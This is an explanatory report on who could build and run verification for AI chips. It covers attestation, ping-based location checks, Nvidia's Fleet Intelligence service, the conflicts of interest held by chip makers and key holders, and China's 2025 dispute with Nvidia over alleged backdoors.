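# Who should build and run verification for AI chips: the roles of chip makers, cloud providers, AI developers, governments and independent inspectors

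## What would it take for an AI chip to prove where it is or what it is doing?

An AI chip is a processor for training and running AI models in data centres, such as Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs and Google's TPUs. Verification of AI chips means gathering evidence that lets one party (the verifier) check another party's claim about its chips without relying on the word of the party making the claim (the prover). For example, a company might tell an export regulator that its chips are still in the country it named when it bought them, or a government might tell a rival government that none of its data centres is training a model that a treaty forbids.

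Laws already depend on claims about where AI chips are and what they are doing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 operations. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, examined what such rules assume about the hardware. Export controls depend on someone being able to tell where a chip went after the sale and who ended up using it, but they provide no way to find out. The EU threshold relies on developers' self-reported figures.

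### From the designer to the user

Nvidia dominates the design of AI chips and also writes their firmware, the low-level software that controls how a chip starts and behaves. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs), fabricates the processors on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. It then packages them with memory from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron, the only three suppliers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that inspectors could feasibly track every new chip from the factory onwards because so few companies operate at this end of the chain.

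After chips leave the foundry, more companies become involved. Nvidia's annual report for fiscal 2026 lists board makers, distributors and original design manufacturers, which build servers, among its direct customers. Many of them buy for someone else. Nvidia estimated that end customers in the United States and Europe accounted for 76% of its data-centre revenue from companies headquartered in Taiwan. Cloud providers then install the servers and rent out time on them. Nvidia's results for the same year name Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle among the first to deploy its Rubin chips. Finally, AI developers rent or own the chips and decide what they compute. One company can have several of these roles. Google, for example, designs TPUs, rents them out and trains its own models on them.

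The designer can list every chip it sold but may lose track of them after the first sale. The cloud provider knows who pays the bill, and often only the developer knows what the chips are working on. Outsiders know even less. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which Epoch traced 15.7 million to an owning company. Between hundreds of thousands and millions of the rest have no known owner. Knowing who owns a chip also does not establish where it is. Epoch's catalogue of data centres, compiled from permits, company documents and satellite images, accounts for 15% of the chips, although Epoch looked only for large sites.

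### Where, who and what

A verifier may want to know where a chip is, who is using it, or what it is computing. Evidence of one is rarely enough to establish another.

A trusted server can help check a chip's location by timing the chip's signed reply. Because no signal can travel faster than light, the delay limits how far the chip can be from the server.

A chip's circuits don't record who is using it, which depends on contracts and company ownership. Identifying the user takes a know-your-customer check, in which a seller or cloud provider asks who the customer is, who owns it and what it wants the chips for. Ansari sees coordination among providers as the weak point, because a customer whom one provider turns away can split its work among several others. Confirming a chip's location does little to identify its user, since a customer on another continent can rent a chip that is in the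 building its owner declared. *Verification of Frontier AI*, by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, lists renting capacity in another jurisdiction among the ways around location-based checks.

What the chip computes is by far the hardest of the three to verify. It involves several questions. These include how much compute a training run used, what data and techniques went into it, and how many chips worked on it together (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*). Regulators and treaty partners will often want to confirm a negative, such as that no forbidden training took place. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that to confirm that something is not happening, a verifier often has to check every way in which it could happen.

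### The basic exchange

Most proposals for getting evidence from a chip start with attestation, in which the chip signs a statement of its identity and the firmware and settings it is running. *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes the general architecture for attestation. They wrote it for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards.

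The preparation happens in the factory. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key, which on Nvidia's H100 it fuses into the silicon, and issues a certificate vouching for the public key that matches it. The small part of the chip that holds the secret key is the root of trust, so called because every later check depends on it. When the chip starts, it checks that the firmware carries the manufacturer's signature. It also takes a measurement of that firmware, typically a hash: a short string of digits that comes out differently if anyone has changed the firmware at all. Then, at any later time:

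1. The verifier picks an unpredictable number *n*, called a nonce, and sends it to the chip.
2. The chip combines *n* with its measurement *m* and signs the pair with its secret key *k*, giving *s* = Sign(*k*; *n*, *m*).
3. The verifier uses the public key to check *s*, confirms that the returned *n* is the one it sent, and compares *m* with a reference value, the measurement that the manufacturer has published for firmware it considers good.

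A valid signature means that the reply came from something holding a key the manufacturer vouched for. The nonce stops the prover from replaying an old reply, since nobody could have signed *n* before the verifier chose it. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the nonce shows that the signature is recent, but not that the measurement is. A chip may have taken the measurement when it started, weeks earlier, and stored it.

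Commercial chips already do this. Nvidia's introduction to its reference-value service lists what the company measures on a GPU: the firmware, the hardware configuration, the chip's states at start-up and while running, the driver's microcode and some proprietary signed data. According to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, the result includes a true-or-false field for the nonce and a success-or-fail field for the match with reference values.

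Attestation, as Nvidia describes it, shows that the hardware is genuine and runs authentic firmware, but not what workload the customer is running. A genuine H100 with the right firmware passes whether it is training a frontier model or simulating the weather. The basic exchange does not reveal the chip's location either; Harack and colleagues note that the verifier need not know where the machine is. Firmware with an undiscovered flaw also passes, because it matches its reference value, and anyone who extracts the secret key, or compromises the factory process that installs it, can forge replies.

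Confidential computing runs a program in a hardware-protected area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Attestation can then cover the program as well as the firmware. Two parties who distrust each other can both inspect the code beforehand, supply data without showing it to each other, and receive only the result. The attestation is good evidence that a particular computation ran, but poor evidence that nothing else ran on that chip at another time or on other chips.

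Sources disagree on how far confidential computing scales. Ansari, relying on an earlier report, says current GPU versions do not support workloads spread over many chips, which would rule out frontier training. Harack and colleagues note that Nvidia advertises its Blackwell generation as doing confidential computing across large clusters at close to normal speed. Although the advertisement is not a test, Ansari's objection looks outdated for the newest hardware. Physical attack remains a stronger objection. Nvidia did not design the H100's protection to withstand a sophisticated attacker with physical access to the chip, and the UN board doubts that confidential computing is secure against everything a state can do.

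### On the chip or beside it

A verification mechanism can be on-chip, built into the chip's circuits or firmware, or off-chip, in a camera, a power meter or a device on the network cable.

On-chip mechanisms are close to the computation, are hard for an ordinary owner to tamper with, and can tie the check to a penalty, such as slowing a chip whose licence has lapsed. Some need only new firmware, which is how *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes to add automated location checks. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that current hardware lacks the necessary mechanism, and that it can't be added to chips already in use unless they already have certain firmware. The two positions are compatible because installed chips differ. The H100 contains a protected area that could run a location check, but many others do not, so a firmware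 update would leave those chips unchecked until they wear out.

New circuits raise a worse problem, at least when the verifier distrusts the manufacturer. Harack and colleagues report that no known technique can image the tens of billions of transistors in a finished advanced chip, across dozens of layers, without destroying it. Destroying a sample chip to inspect it does not help much, because there is no known way to prove that two chips are identical. The alternative is to watch the chip being designed and made, but the companies involved guard their methods as trade secrets, so a verifier who took no part in that work has to trust whoever did.

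Off-chip devices avoid this because they can be simple. A monitor on a network cable does not need the most advanced manufacturing, so both sides can build it together or take it apart afterwards, and Harack and colleagues think such devices might take as little as several months of focused work. How much they can reveal depends on what they record. The UN board says that power meters and bandwidth monitors cannot attest to the content of a computation, while Harack and colleagues say that off-chip hardware can supply nearly any kind of information. The second claim depends on a more ambitious device that takes a cryptographic fingerprint of all the traffic passing through it, so that the prover can later reveal the data and show that it matches. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops such a method. It yields raw evidence that someone must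 still analyse, and it does not help find chips that the prover never declared.

### What exists now

Ansari collected 20 mechanisms from the literature and graded each for readiness. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have a functional prototype or a production system. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no basic research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are concepts with no clear way to build them. The table groups the main monitoring and verification mechanisms by the claim they help check.

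| Ansari's grade | Where the chip is | Who uses it | What it computes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Physical inspection; analysis of trade data | Cloud providers' billing records | Power monitoring (coarse); workload classification with a cooperative provider |
| Near-term | Location checks in software; a chip registry | Know-your-customer checks | Workload classification that resists evasion |
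| Requires R&D | Location hardware with strong tamper resistance | | Counting operations on the chip; attesting workloads; cryptographic proof of training |
| Speculative | | | Joint cryptographic approval of training runs by several parties |

The right-hand column matters most. Workload classification has a high grade because software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power draw and network use, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work. Most of the mechanisms that would work against such an operator are in the third row.

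The options for counting operations on the chip illustrate how the rows differ. The H100 already has counters for this, which engineers use for debugging, but Ansari considers them the weakest option against cheating because they are accessible through firmware. One alternative is to spread thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would take up half a percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors, though Ansari suspects that 40,000 is too few once designers add protection against physical attack. Another is to put a separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip, where it would monitor everything going in and out. Nobody has published how much this would slow the chip down.

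The grades are one engineer's reading of published work, using the more conservative figure wherever sources disagreed. A secret programme could be further along. The grades also depend on the opponent. A company dodging a reporting rule will mostly try to modify firmware or disguise its workload, and signed firmware and secure start-up prevent much of that. A well-funded group can try to read keys from a chip's power consumption or disrupt its checks with voltage spikes. A state laboratory can edit the circuits of individual chips, although hardly of thousands. The larger danger at that level is a back door inserted during design or in the foundry. Ansari proposes aiming for hardware on which tampering leaves traces that an inspector can find later, which is a less demanding goal than hardware nobody can break. Even so, the experts the UN board consulted disagreed widely on hardware verification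 between states, and the most pessimistic thought it impossible.

### Five jobs

All of these mechanisms depend on people and institutions. Birkholz and colleagues divide attestation into separate roles: one party vouches for the device, another supplies the reference values, a verifier appraises the evidence, and a "relying party" decides what to do with the result. They allow one body to take several roles or to share a role with others. Intel's documentation describes a shared case, in which a machine with an Intel processor and an Nvidia GPU goes through two independent verifiers, one from each company. Nvidia's verifier appraises the GPU, so the GPU's maker still judges its own product. Extending these roles from attestation to chip verification in general gives five jobs.

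1. Building the mechanism. Someone designs the circuit, firmware or external device and gets it into data centres. On an advanced chip, whoever does this could hide a back door that no later inspection would reliably find.
2. Holding its keys. The holder signs firmware and vouches for each chip's identity, and could therefore make altered firmware or a counterfeit chip pass as genuine.
3. Operating it. This means sending the challenges, running the servers, maintaining the meters and keeping the records, for millions of chips over years.
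4. Checking its output. AI chips break down often, as Harack and colleagues warn, so a chip that stops replying may be dead, under repair or on its way to a smuggler, and someone has to find out which.
5. Acting on a violation. The response might be an inspection, a fine, a refusal to ship more chips, or a command that disables the ones in question. Disabling them from a distance still requires R&D by Ansari's grading, and he expects many states to find it unacceptable for any single government to hold that power.

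## What can chip makers build and run on their own?

A company that sells chips with attestation has already built one verification mechanism, and it holds the cryptographic keys. Nvidia also runs a monitoring service on top of that mechanism, called Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025 and made generally available in May 2026. The service mainly helps data centres keep their machines running by warning them about overheating, faulty memory or badly configured drivers. The same data can also help show which chips a customer has, whether their firmware is genuine and roughly where they are.

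### How Fleet Intelligence checks a chip

The customer installs an agent, a small program that runs on each server and sends readings to Nvidia's cloud. Nvidia introduced the service as opt-in and said its GPUs contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. The agent cannot change the server's settings, and its code is open source, so customers can check what it collects.

The service checks each GPU's integrity once a day, or whenever the customer asks, using the basic attestation exchange. According to Nvidia, the agent collects signed measurements from the running GPU and sends them to the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service, which compares them with a reference integrity manifest. Nvidia generates this file of reference values with each build of the vBIOS, the GPU's start-up firmware. The customer's dashboard shows whether the GPU passed or failed.

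A failed check is a reason to investigate further, since either tampering or outdated firmware can cause it. Some checks stop before they reach the comparison step. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes, version 1.7 added a separate error for GPUs on which a protocol needed for attestation is unavailable.

Customers who would rather not send their evidence to Nvidia can run the comparison themselves with a verifier that Nvidia provides. Intel also offers a local verifier, which doesn't call Nvidia's attestation service during the check but still gets the manifests and the status of the chips' certificates from Nvidia. Nvidia decides which firmware counts as good and which certificates remain valid, wherever the comparison takes place.

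The integrity check works only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. On Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, the agent collects readings such as temperature and power draw but no signed evidence of identity. Nvidia later extended this lighter monitoring to Ampere and Ada Lovelace, which also predate Blackwell. The integrity check therefore doesn't cover the chips that export enforcement has focused on most. According to TechInformed, the smuggling schemes that US prosecutors were pursuing in late 2025 allegedly involved H100s and H200s worth at least tens of millions of dollars. The H100 can nonetheless perform attestation. Census Labs, a security firm, tested it on H100s in Google's cloud in 2025, using Nvidia's attestation service among others, and found that the core steps worked as expected.

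The service's inventory may be its most useful product for an export regulator. Nvidia's documentation page *Get inventory report* describes a signed, downloadable list of machines. The list shows when each machine was enrolled and, if it has left, when it was removed. An auditor can use the signature to confirm that the customer has not edited the file, but not to find machines that the customer never enrolled.

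The inventory's design also reflects its origins as a maintenance tool. Customers can have the service automatically remove machines from the dashboard after they have been offline for some time, but an investigator looking for smuggled chips would be especially interested in those machines. Nvidia still keeps them in the inventory report, along with a log of the automatic removals. An early version of the service listed duplicate serial numbers for some of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs. Nvidia has since fixed the bug, but in an export audit such an error could make two chips look like one.

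### Timing a chip's replies

Attestation shows which chip is replying but not where it is. GPS is a poor way to locate it, because satellite signals are unreliable inside data centres and easy to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, cites researchers who built a working GPS attack for about $200. Looking up the chip's internet address is no safer, because the chip's owner can route the traffic through another country. IAPS thinks such methods may be good enough for a company that has little to gain from cheating and much to lose if a regulator finds out, but stopping smugglers requires a method that is harder to fake.

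Ping-based location verification adds timing to the attestation exchange. A landmark server, which is a trusted server at a known place, sends the chip a nonce and measures how long the signed reply takes. The chip cannot reply early because it must receive the nonce before signing it. The owner's equipment carries the messages and can delay them, but it cannot sign for the chip.

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the signal has on average at most *t*/2 milliseconds for each direction, so the distance *d* between chip and server is limited to

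*d* ≤ 200 × *t*/2 = 100*t* km.

A reply that takes 8 ms therefore puts the chip within 800 km of the landmark. A radio link can be faster than fibre, so a cautious verifier would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which nothing can beat. The limit is then 150*t* km, or 1,200 km for the same reply. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip that answers a landmark in Singapore within 8 ms cannot be in Shenzhen on either assumption. Slower replies leave more room for doubt:

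| Round trip to Singapore | Maximum distance in fibre | Maximum distance at light speed in vacuum | Could the chip be in Shenzhen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 ms | 800 km | 1,200 km | No |
| 17 ms | 1,700 km | 2,550 km | No, but only just |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km | Only with a link faster than fibre |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | 4,500 km | Yes |

A fast reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow one could come from a chip nearby or far away. The measured time includes the time the chip takes to sign its reply, and each millisecond of signing adds 100 to 150 km to the maximum possible distance. Internet traffic also takes detours. IAPS gives the example of a packet from Moscow to New York that goes through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, and covers 11,050 km between cities 7,500 km apart. So a reply that takes 30 ms to reach Singapore might come from Shenzhen,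 or from Kuala Lumpur over a congested or indirect connection.

Many honest owners will therefore fail to prove where their chips are. Bangkok is about 1,400 km from Singapore, and a round trip through straight fibre would take 14 ms. If signing, detours and congestion add more than about 3 ms, a verifier that assumes signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum can no longer rule out Shenzhen. After some experiments with real ping times, IAPS estimated that such failures might occur in more than half of cases if the verifier uses the vacuum speed. Chips in one building usually share a network connection, so they would tend to pass or fail together. A landmark in Bangkok could solve the problem for a whole data centre at once.

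Location is harder to verify near borders. Qingdao, in China, is about 600 km from Seoul, so a landmark in Seoul must receive a chip's reply within 4 ms to rule out Qingdao, assuming the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum. The Russian exclave of Kaliningrad is only about 100 km from Gdansk in Poland, so a landmark in Gdansk would need a reply within two-thirds of a millisecond. IAPS regards finding a chip anywhere in the world as an unsolved problem, but thinks it is feasible to confirm that a chip is outside a restricted country, and that this feature is probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible.

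The chip also has to be plugged in and connected to a network. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out that chips cannot respond to pings during shipping or in a warehouse, so pings would not detect a diversion between the exporter and the data centre. A landmark also cannot reach a chip whose owner keeps it on an isolated network.

Evasion is possible even when a chip replies. A well-resourced owner can interfere with the timing or attack the landmark servers, and a stolen key would let another device answer in the chip's place. *Near-Term Verification Methods* recommends a denser network of landmarks around countries where diversion is likely, and a central registry that ties each chip to a declared place. With landmarks closer by, chips at their declared places reply faster, so the verifier can set a stricter time limit. With a registry, the verifier knows which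 chips should reply and from where, and can follow up on those that stop replying or never reply. A sudden change in a chip's usual reply time would be another reason to investigate, although a change in the data centre's network connection could also cause one. IAPS judges that pings and a registry together would probably make large-scale evasion impractical for most actors other than states.

Developers have built a rudimentary prototype of delay-based location checks for the H100. Nvidia has confirmed that it is working on checks that use the delay between a chip and its own servers, reportedly starting with Blackwell. It now presents Fleet Intelligence as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits.

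How much a regulator could rely on that location depends on how the service obtains it. The release notes mention location fields, including one for each "compute zone" (a group of machines at one site), but do not explain how the service fills them in. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* for version 1.1 told customers to assign machines to zones themselves. Since version 1.4.1, the agent has done this automatically, but it runs on the customer's own server and its code is public, so a dishonest customer could run an altered copy. An altered agent could falsify a location that it simply reports, but it would not help the customer get a signed reply to Nvidia's server any sooner.

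### Google and AMD

Reuters reported in 2025 that Google tracks the location of its own AI chips. This is easier for Google than for Nvidia as long as the chips stay in Google's data centres, because Google owns the chips, controls the buildings and the network, and can have its staff count the machines. The tracking helps an outside regulator only if Google shares its records, and the regulator would have to trust those records unless it had some way to check them. Where Google rents out Nvidia's chips, the chip makers can still do the checking. In the Census Labs test on Google's cloud, Intel and Nvidia provided the attestation services.

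AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, could in principle build the same kind of system. *Near-Term Verification Methods* names both companies as candidates to supply the firmware and set up the landmark servers, but the working examples it describes are the H100 prototype and Nvidia's own project. A location scheme that covered only Nvidia's chips would leave out AMD's and Google's.

### Where a chip maker needs help

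The jobs a chip maker can most easily do alone are building an on-chip mechanism and holding its keys, and Nvidia already does both for attestation. Whether customers and foreign governments should accept that arrangement is a separate question.

The system works only if the customer installs the agent, gives it a network connection and keeps it running. Nvidia said in November 2026 that Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is about half a percent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's estimate, which includes other companies' chips. When Nvidia first described the software, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* warned that making it optional might limit its usefulness against smugglers. A smuggler has no reason to enrol. It can buy servers through a front company and move them without installing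 the agent, and Fleet Intelligence will have no record of the chips.

Honest companies have reasons to adopt Nvidia's tool voluntarily, including the hope of smoother export approvals. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, interviewed Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that sells Nvidia systems and has a hub in Malaysia. Rudometkin said the company would adopt the tool if promising to do so helped its customers get approved for GPUs. Companies that volunteer for this reason are probably not the ones a regulator most needs to watch.

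Nvidia started to move away from a purely voluntary system on 30 November 2026, when it said it would require Fleet Intelligence for neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) based outside the United States. This should bring in some companies that would not have volunteered. The requirement does not cover other kinds of buyer, and a neocloud could still enrol most of its machines and quietly sell the rest. To catch that, Nvidia would have to compare the enrolled serial numbers with those of the chips the company had bought. Many chips are sold through server makers and distributors, so Nvidia would need their sales records too.

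Nvidia can check much of the system's output by itself, because software compares the measurements and checking reply times against a distance limit is simple arithmetic. Finding out why a chip has failed or stopped replying takes people. Nvidia says it will continue to visit customers' sites after delivery to confirm that its products are where they should be. *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* (Morales, 2026) relays a report that Nvidia had also sent out field inspectors and called customers to check that their businesses were genuine. These visits can catch things that software misses, such as a server that was never unpacked. But a supplier has no general power to search a building or seize a company's records, and the customers with the most to hide are the least likely to agree to a visit.

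A supplier can remain uncertain about its own customer, as Nvidia was about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under US investigation over alleged chip smuggling. In his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips to China and that Nvidia was still looking into the matter. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reported that he acknowledged at the same hearing that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled. In his testimony, Huang described Fleet Intelligence as a tool to help detect and prevent smuggling, but said that no company could stop it alone and that industry and government would have to work together.

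A chip maker can penalise a customer mainly by refusing to sell to it. Nvidia reportedly did this in 2026, when it cut its list of authorised customers in Asia. The threat matters to a cloud company that wants the next generation of chips, but much less to a front company set up for a single order. Fines, seizures and prosecutions are up to governments. A customer that Nvidia drops keeps the chips it already has, and Fleet Intelligence cannot slow them down or switch them off because it is read-only.

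## Why might a customer or a foreign government distrust the chip maker's system?

Customers can read the Fleet Intelligence agent's code, but they can't check the firmware and circuits underneath in the same way. Nvidia, or the US government acting through it, could have hidden a backdoor there. Customers and governments may also doubt that a company will report buyers who bring it revenue. Nvidia's keys also determine which chips and firmware pass as genuine, so whoever holds the keys can make a false statement look true. Addressing one of these concerns often does little to address the others.

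### China's dispute with Nvidia

Fear of hidden access became public in 2025 over the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China to stay within US export limits. On 15 July, Nvidia said it would soon resume H20 sales after a US ban. Six days later, China's Ministry of State Security warned that foreign manufacturers might build backdoors (hidden means of access) into chips and use them to control devices remotely. It recommended domestic chips for sensitive posts. Congress was then considering a bill to require location checks on exported AI chips, and the White House's AI Action Plan, published that month, called for exploring such checks.

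On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip and submit supporting documents. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the regulator cited the American lawmakers' demand for tracking and said US experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. The regulator did not describe any flaw that an outsider could test.

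A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and according to Geopolitechs the fines that might have followed were at most 500,000 yuan, about $70,000. A formal cybersecurity review would have been a greater threat. In 2023 the regulator reviewed the US memory maker Micron and failed it in less than two months. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products, and other Chinese companies became wary of buying them.

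Nvidia denied the same day that its chips had backdoors or gave anyone remote access. In August it published a longer reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which also addressed Americans who wanted such controls. The reply mainly argues that a built-in kill switch creates a single point of failure, which hackers and hostile states could exploit. It cites the Clipper Chip as a precedent, an encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993 with a way for the authorities to decrypt messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it. Nvidia did not object to optional monitoring software that the user controls.

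This is a good argument against building kill switches, but it could not show whether the H20 already had one, because Nvidia offered no evidence beyond its own word.

Asia Times relayed reports in August that Chinese authorities had discouraged companies from using Nvidia's H20 chip, especially for government-related work, and that the internet regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to suspend their orders. A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster called the chip unsafe, outdated and bad for the environment, according to The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*. In September the regulator told companies to cancel orders for another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) reported that several had planned to buy tens of thousands.

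In January 2026 the United States eased its licensing policy for the more powerful H200, but Beijing told its customs officers to keep the chip out (heise online's *USA allow export, but China does not let second-rate AI chips in*). Beijing later relaxed this slightly, and several large internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s, but by early November around 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland (AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026)). On 17 November Nvidia said it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, to China in the quarter ending 25 October, but had since stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume. The company gave no reason (AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)).

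It is hard to tell how much a fear of backdoors drove Beijing's restrictions. Reuters reporting carried by AsiaOne attributes the 2026 restrictions to Beijing's reluctance to depend on US technology. In August 2025, officials were already asking companies why they needed the H20 when they could buy Chinese chips. Security concerns gave Beijing legal grounds for a policy that also helped Huawei and other domestic suppliers. Chinese buyers seem less worried about backdoors. By the end of October 2026, sellers on the mainland's unofficial market were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier.

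The dispute therefore provides little evidence about whether Nvidia's chips contain hidden access. It is better evidence of the political trouble location checks can cause, since a US proposal to require them gave a foreign regulator enough reason to act before any requirement existed.

### Can a chip report its location without a backdoor?

In ping-based verification, the landmark server technically needs only a signed reply from the chip. It does not need to read the chip's memory or be able to disable it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, argues on these grounds in *The Chip Security Act*, its defence of the bill, that location checks need no backdoor, kill switch or spyware. The bill says that it does not require kill switches. The group adds that a software update could introduce the checks without changing the hardware, whereas the Clipper Chip needed special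 circuits and existed to let the authorities read people's messages. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* also says that timing a chip's replies needs neither remote shutdown nor a backdoor.

The checks would also reveal only a rough location, to within about 50 miles (80 km) according to the Action Fund. Even that is optimistic for many sites, because a signal in fibre travels 80 km and back in 0.8 ms, so the landmark would have to be nearby and the chip would have to reply almost instantly. A less precise result would reveal less about the customer but be less useful to a regulator.

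Hoefer, a government-relations strategist, raises a different security objection in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (2025). He warns that a tracking system would itself be a target and could expose sensitive sites. Some of his examples, such as GPS components and location beacons, don't apply to ping-based checks. Another, sending a ping through a proxy network, would add delay and make the chip look farther away. But a registry of the declared locations of millions of AI chips would be valuable to a hostile intelligence service, however the verifier checked those locations.

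Even if a location check needs no hidden access, as the Action Fund argues, customers cannot confirm from outside that the chip has none. A chip with a dormant shutdown function would send the same replies to a landmark server as a chip without one. Years of normal operation would not rule out such a function either, because it might respond only to a command that nobody has sent yet. If location checks were added through a firmware update, customers would have to rely on Nvidia's signature for that update and every later one. The bill limits what the law requires, but a foreign government may suspect that a US intelligence agency would secretly ask for more.

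This reply applies equally to chips without a location check. A customer who thinks Nvidia would hide a kill switch has reason to avoid all of its chips, and adding a documented location check does not make a kill switch much easier to hide. But the check does show the customer that the US government wants to keep some oversight of chips after they are sold. Transformer reports a concern that this could push foreign buyers towards Huawei, although Huawei was still far behind in quality and scale.

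The monitoring software Nvidia defended in 2025 was optional, but neoclouds based outside the United States must now accept Fleet Intelligence to remain in good standing with Nvidia.

### Can a supplier police its own customers?

A chip maker earns money from a sale even if the buyer passes the chips on to a smuggler. The Action Fund quotes David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, as saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because it is profitable. It also cites an estimate that smugglers brought 140,000 chips, worth $5–7 billion, into China in 2024. The group campaigns for the bill, so it has a reason to stress such evidence, but Nvidia's public statements give its complaint some support. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Transformer contrasts this with a New York Times report of vendors openly selling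 restricted H100s in Shenzhen and a Financial Times investigation that traced $1 billion of Nvidia chips to China over three months. By 2026 Huang acknowledged that smuggling was happening.

Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO in November 2026 made the conflict of interest harder to dismiss. The New York Times had reported that US intelligence agencies believed a former executive of Megaspeed, the customer under investigation for alleged smuggling, was passing information to Beijing, and that Huang had had an affair with her. An Associated Press story carried by MPR News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026), says that the AP could not independently confirm the reports of the affair. China denied trying to ensnare Huang, and Nvidia said it had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised national security or its secrets. Megaspeed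 had said there was no evidence that it exported chips to China illegally. It has hired a US law firm to conduct a census of its chips.

Nvidia's board responded by setting up an export control committee, and the company's existing trade compliance team will report to it, according to *NVIDIA Establishes Export Control Committee Following Jensen Huang Resignation* (Bonifacic, 2026). This may make it harder for sales staff or a chief executive to overrule the compliance team, but the board still represents shareholders who benefit from higher sales.

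Nvidia also has reasons to catch smugglers. It could lose export licences over a scandal, and it has reportedly dropped some customers in Asia. Some of its findings can still be useful despite the conflict of interest. If Nvidia reports that a customer has diverted chips, the report is fairly credible because Nvidia loses business by making it. A regulator should give less weight to a report that a large customer has done nothing wrong, or to the absence of a report.

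Foreign governments may worry about the opposite, that Nvidia will be too obedient to Washington. Making Nvidia more independent of its customers would not ease that worry, and closer supervision by a US agency would make it worse.

### What can the holder of the keys do?

Nvidia signs several kinds of statement that attestation depends on. A false one would have different effects in each case:

| What Nvidia vouches for | What a false statement could do |
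|---|---|
| Firmware | Make chips accept a harmful version |
| The list of good measurements | Make harmful firmware pass the comparison |
| A chip's certificate | Make an imitation device pass as a genuine chip |
| The status of a certificate | Make a genuine chip fail, or keep a compromised one in good standing |

If someone used Nvidia's keys to sign harmful firmware and add its measurement to the reference values, every step of the attestation exchange would work as designed, but a chip running that firmware would wrongly pass.

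This could happen even if Nvidia is honest, because someone could steal the keys, an employee could misuse them, or a government could order the company to sign false statements. Those statements would leave a trace, though, because each one carries a signature. Customers who keep the reference files they receive can compare them with other customers' files, which would make it riskier to send a false file to just one of them.

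Certificate status matters because a chip's certificate may never expire. In a sample result Intel publishes for two Nvidia GPUs, the certificates behind the chips' reports run until the end of the year 9999. If someone extracted such a chip's secret key, verifiers would accept reports signed with it until Nvidia revoked the certificate. Nvidia could also revoke an honest customer's certificates. The chips would keep working, but the customer could lose business if its contracts or export licence required the chips to pass attestation.

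### Publishing the code and the design

Publishing source code lets outsiders look for hidden functions and mistakes. A customer that compiles its own copy of the Fleet Intelligence agent from the published code has good reason to think it knows what the agent sends. But the customer still has to trust Nvidia's servers with the data, and it has to trust the GPU's firmware and hardware.

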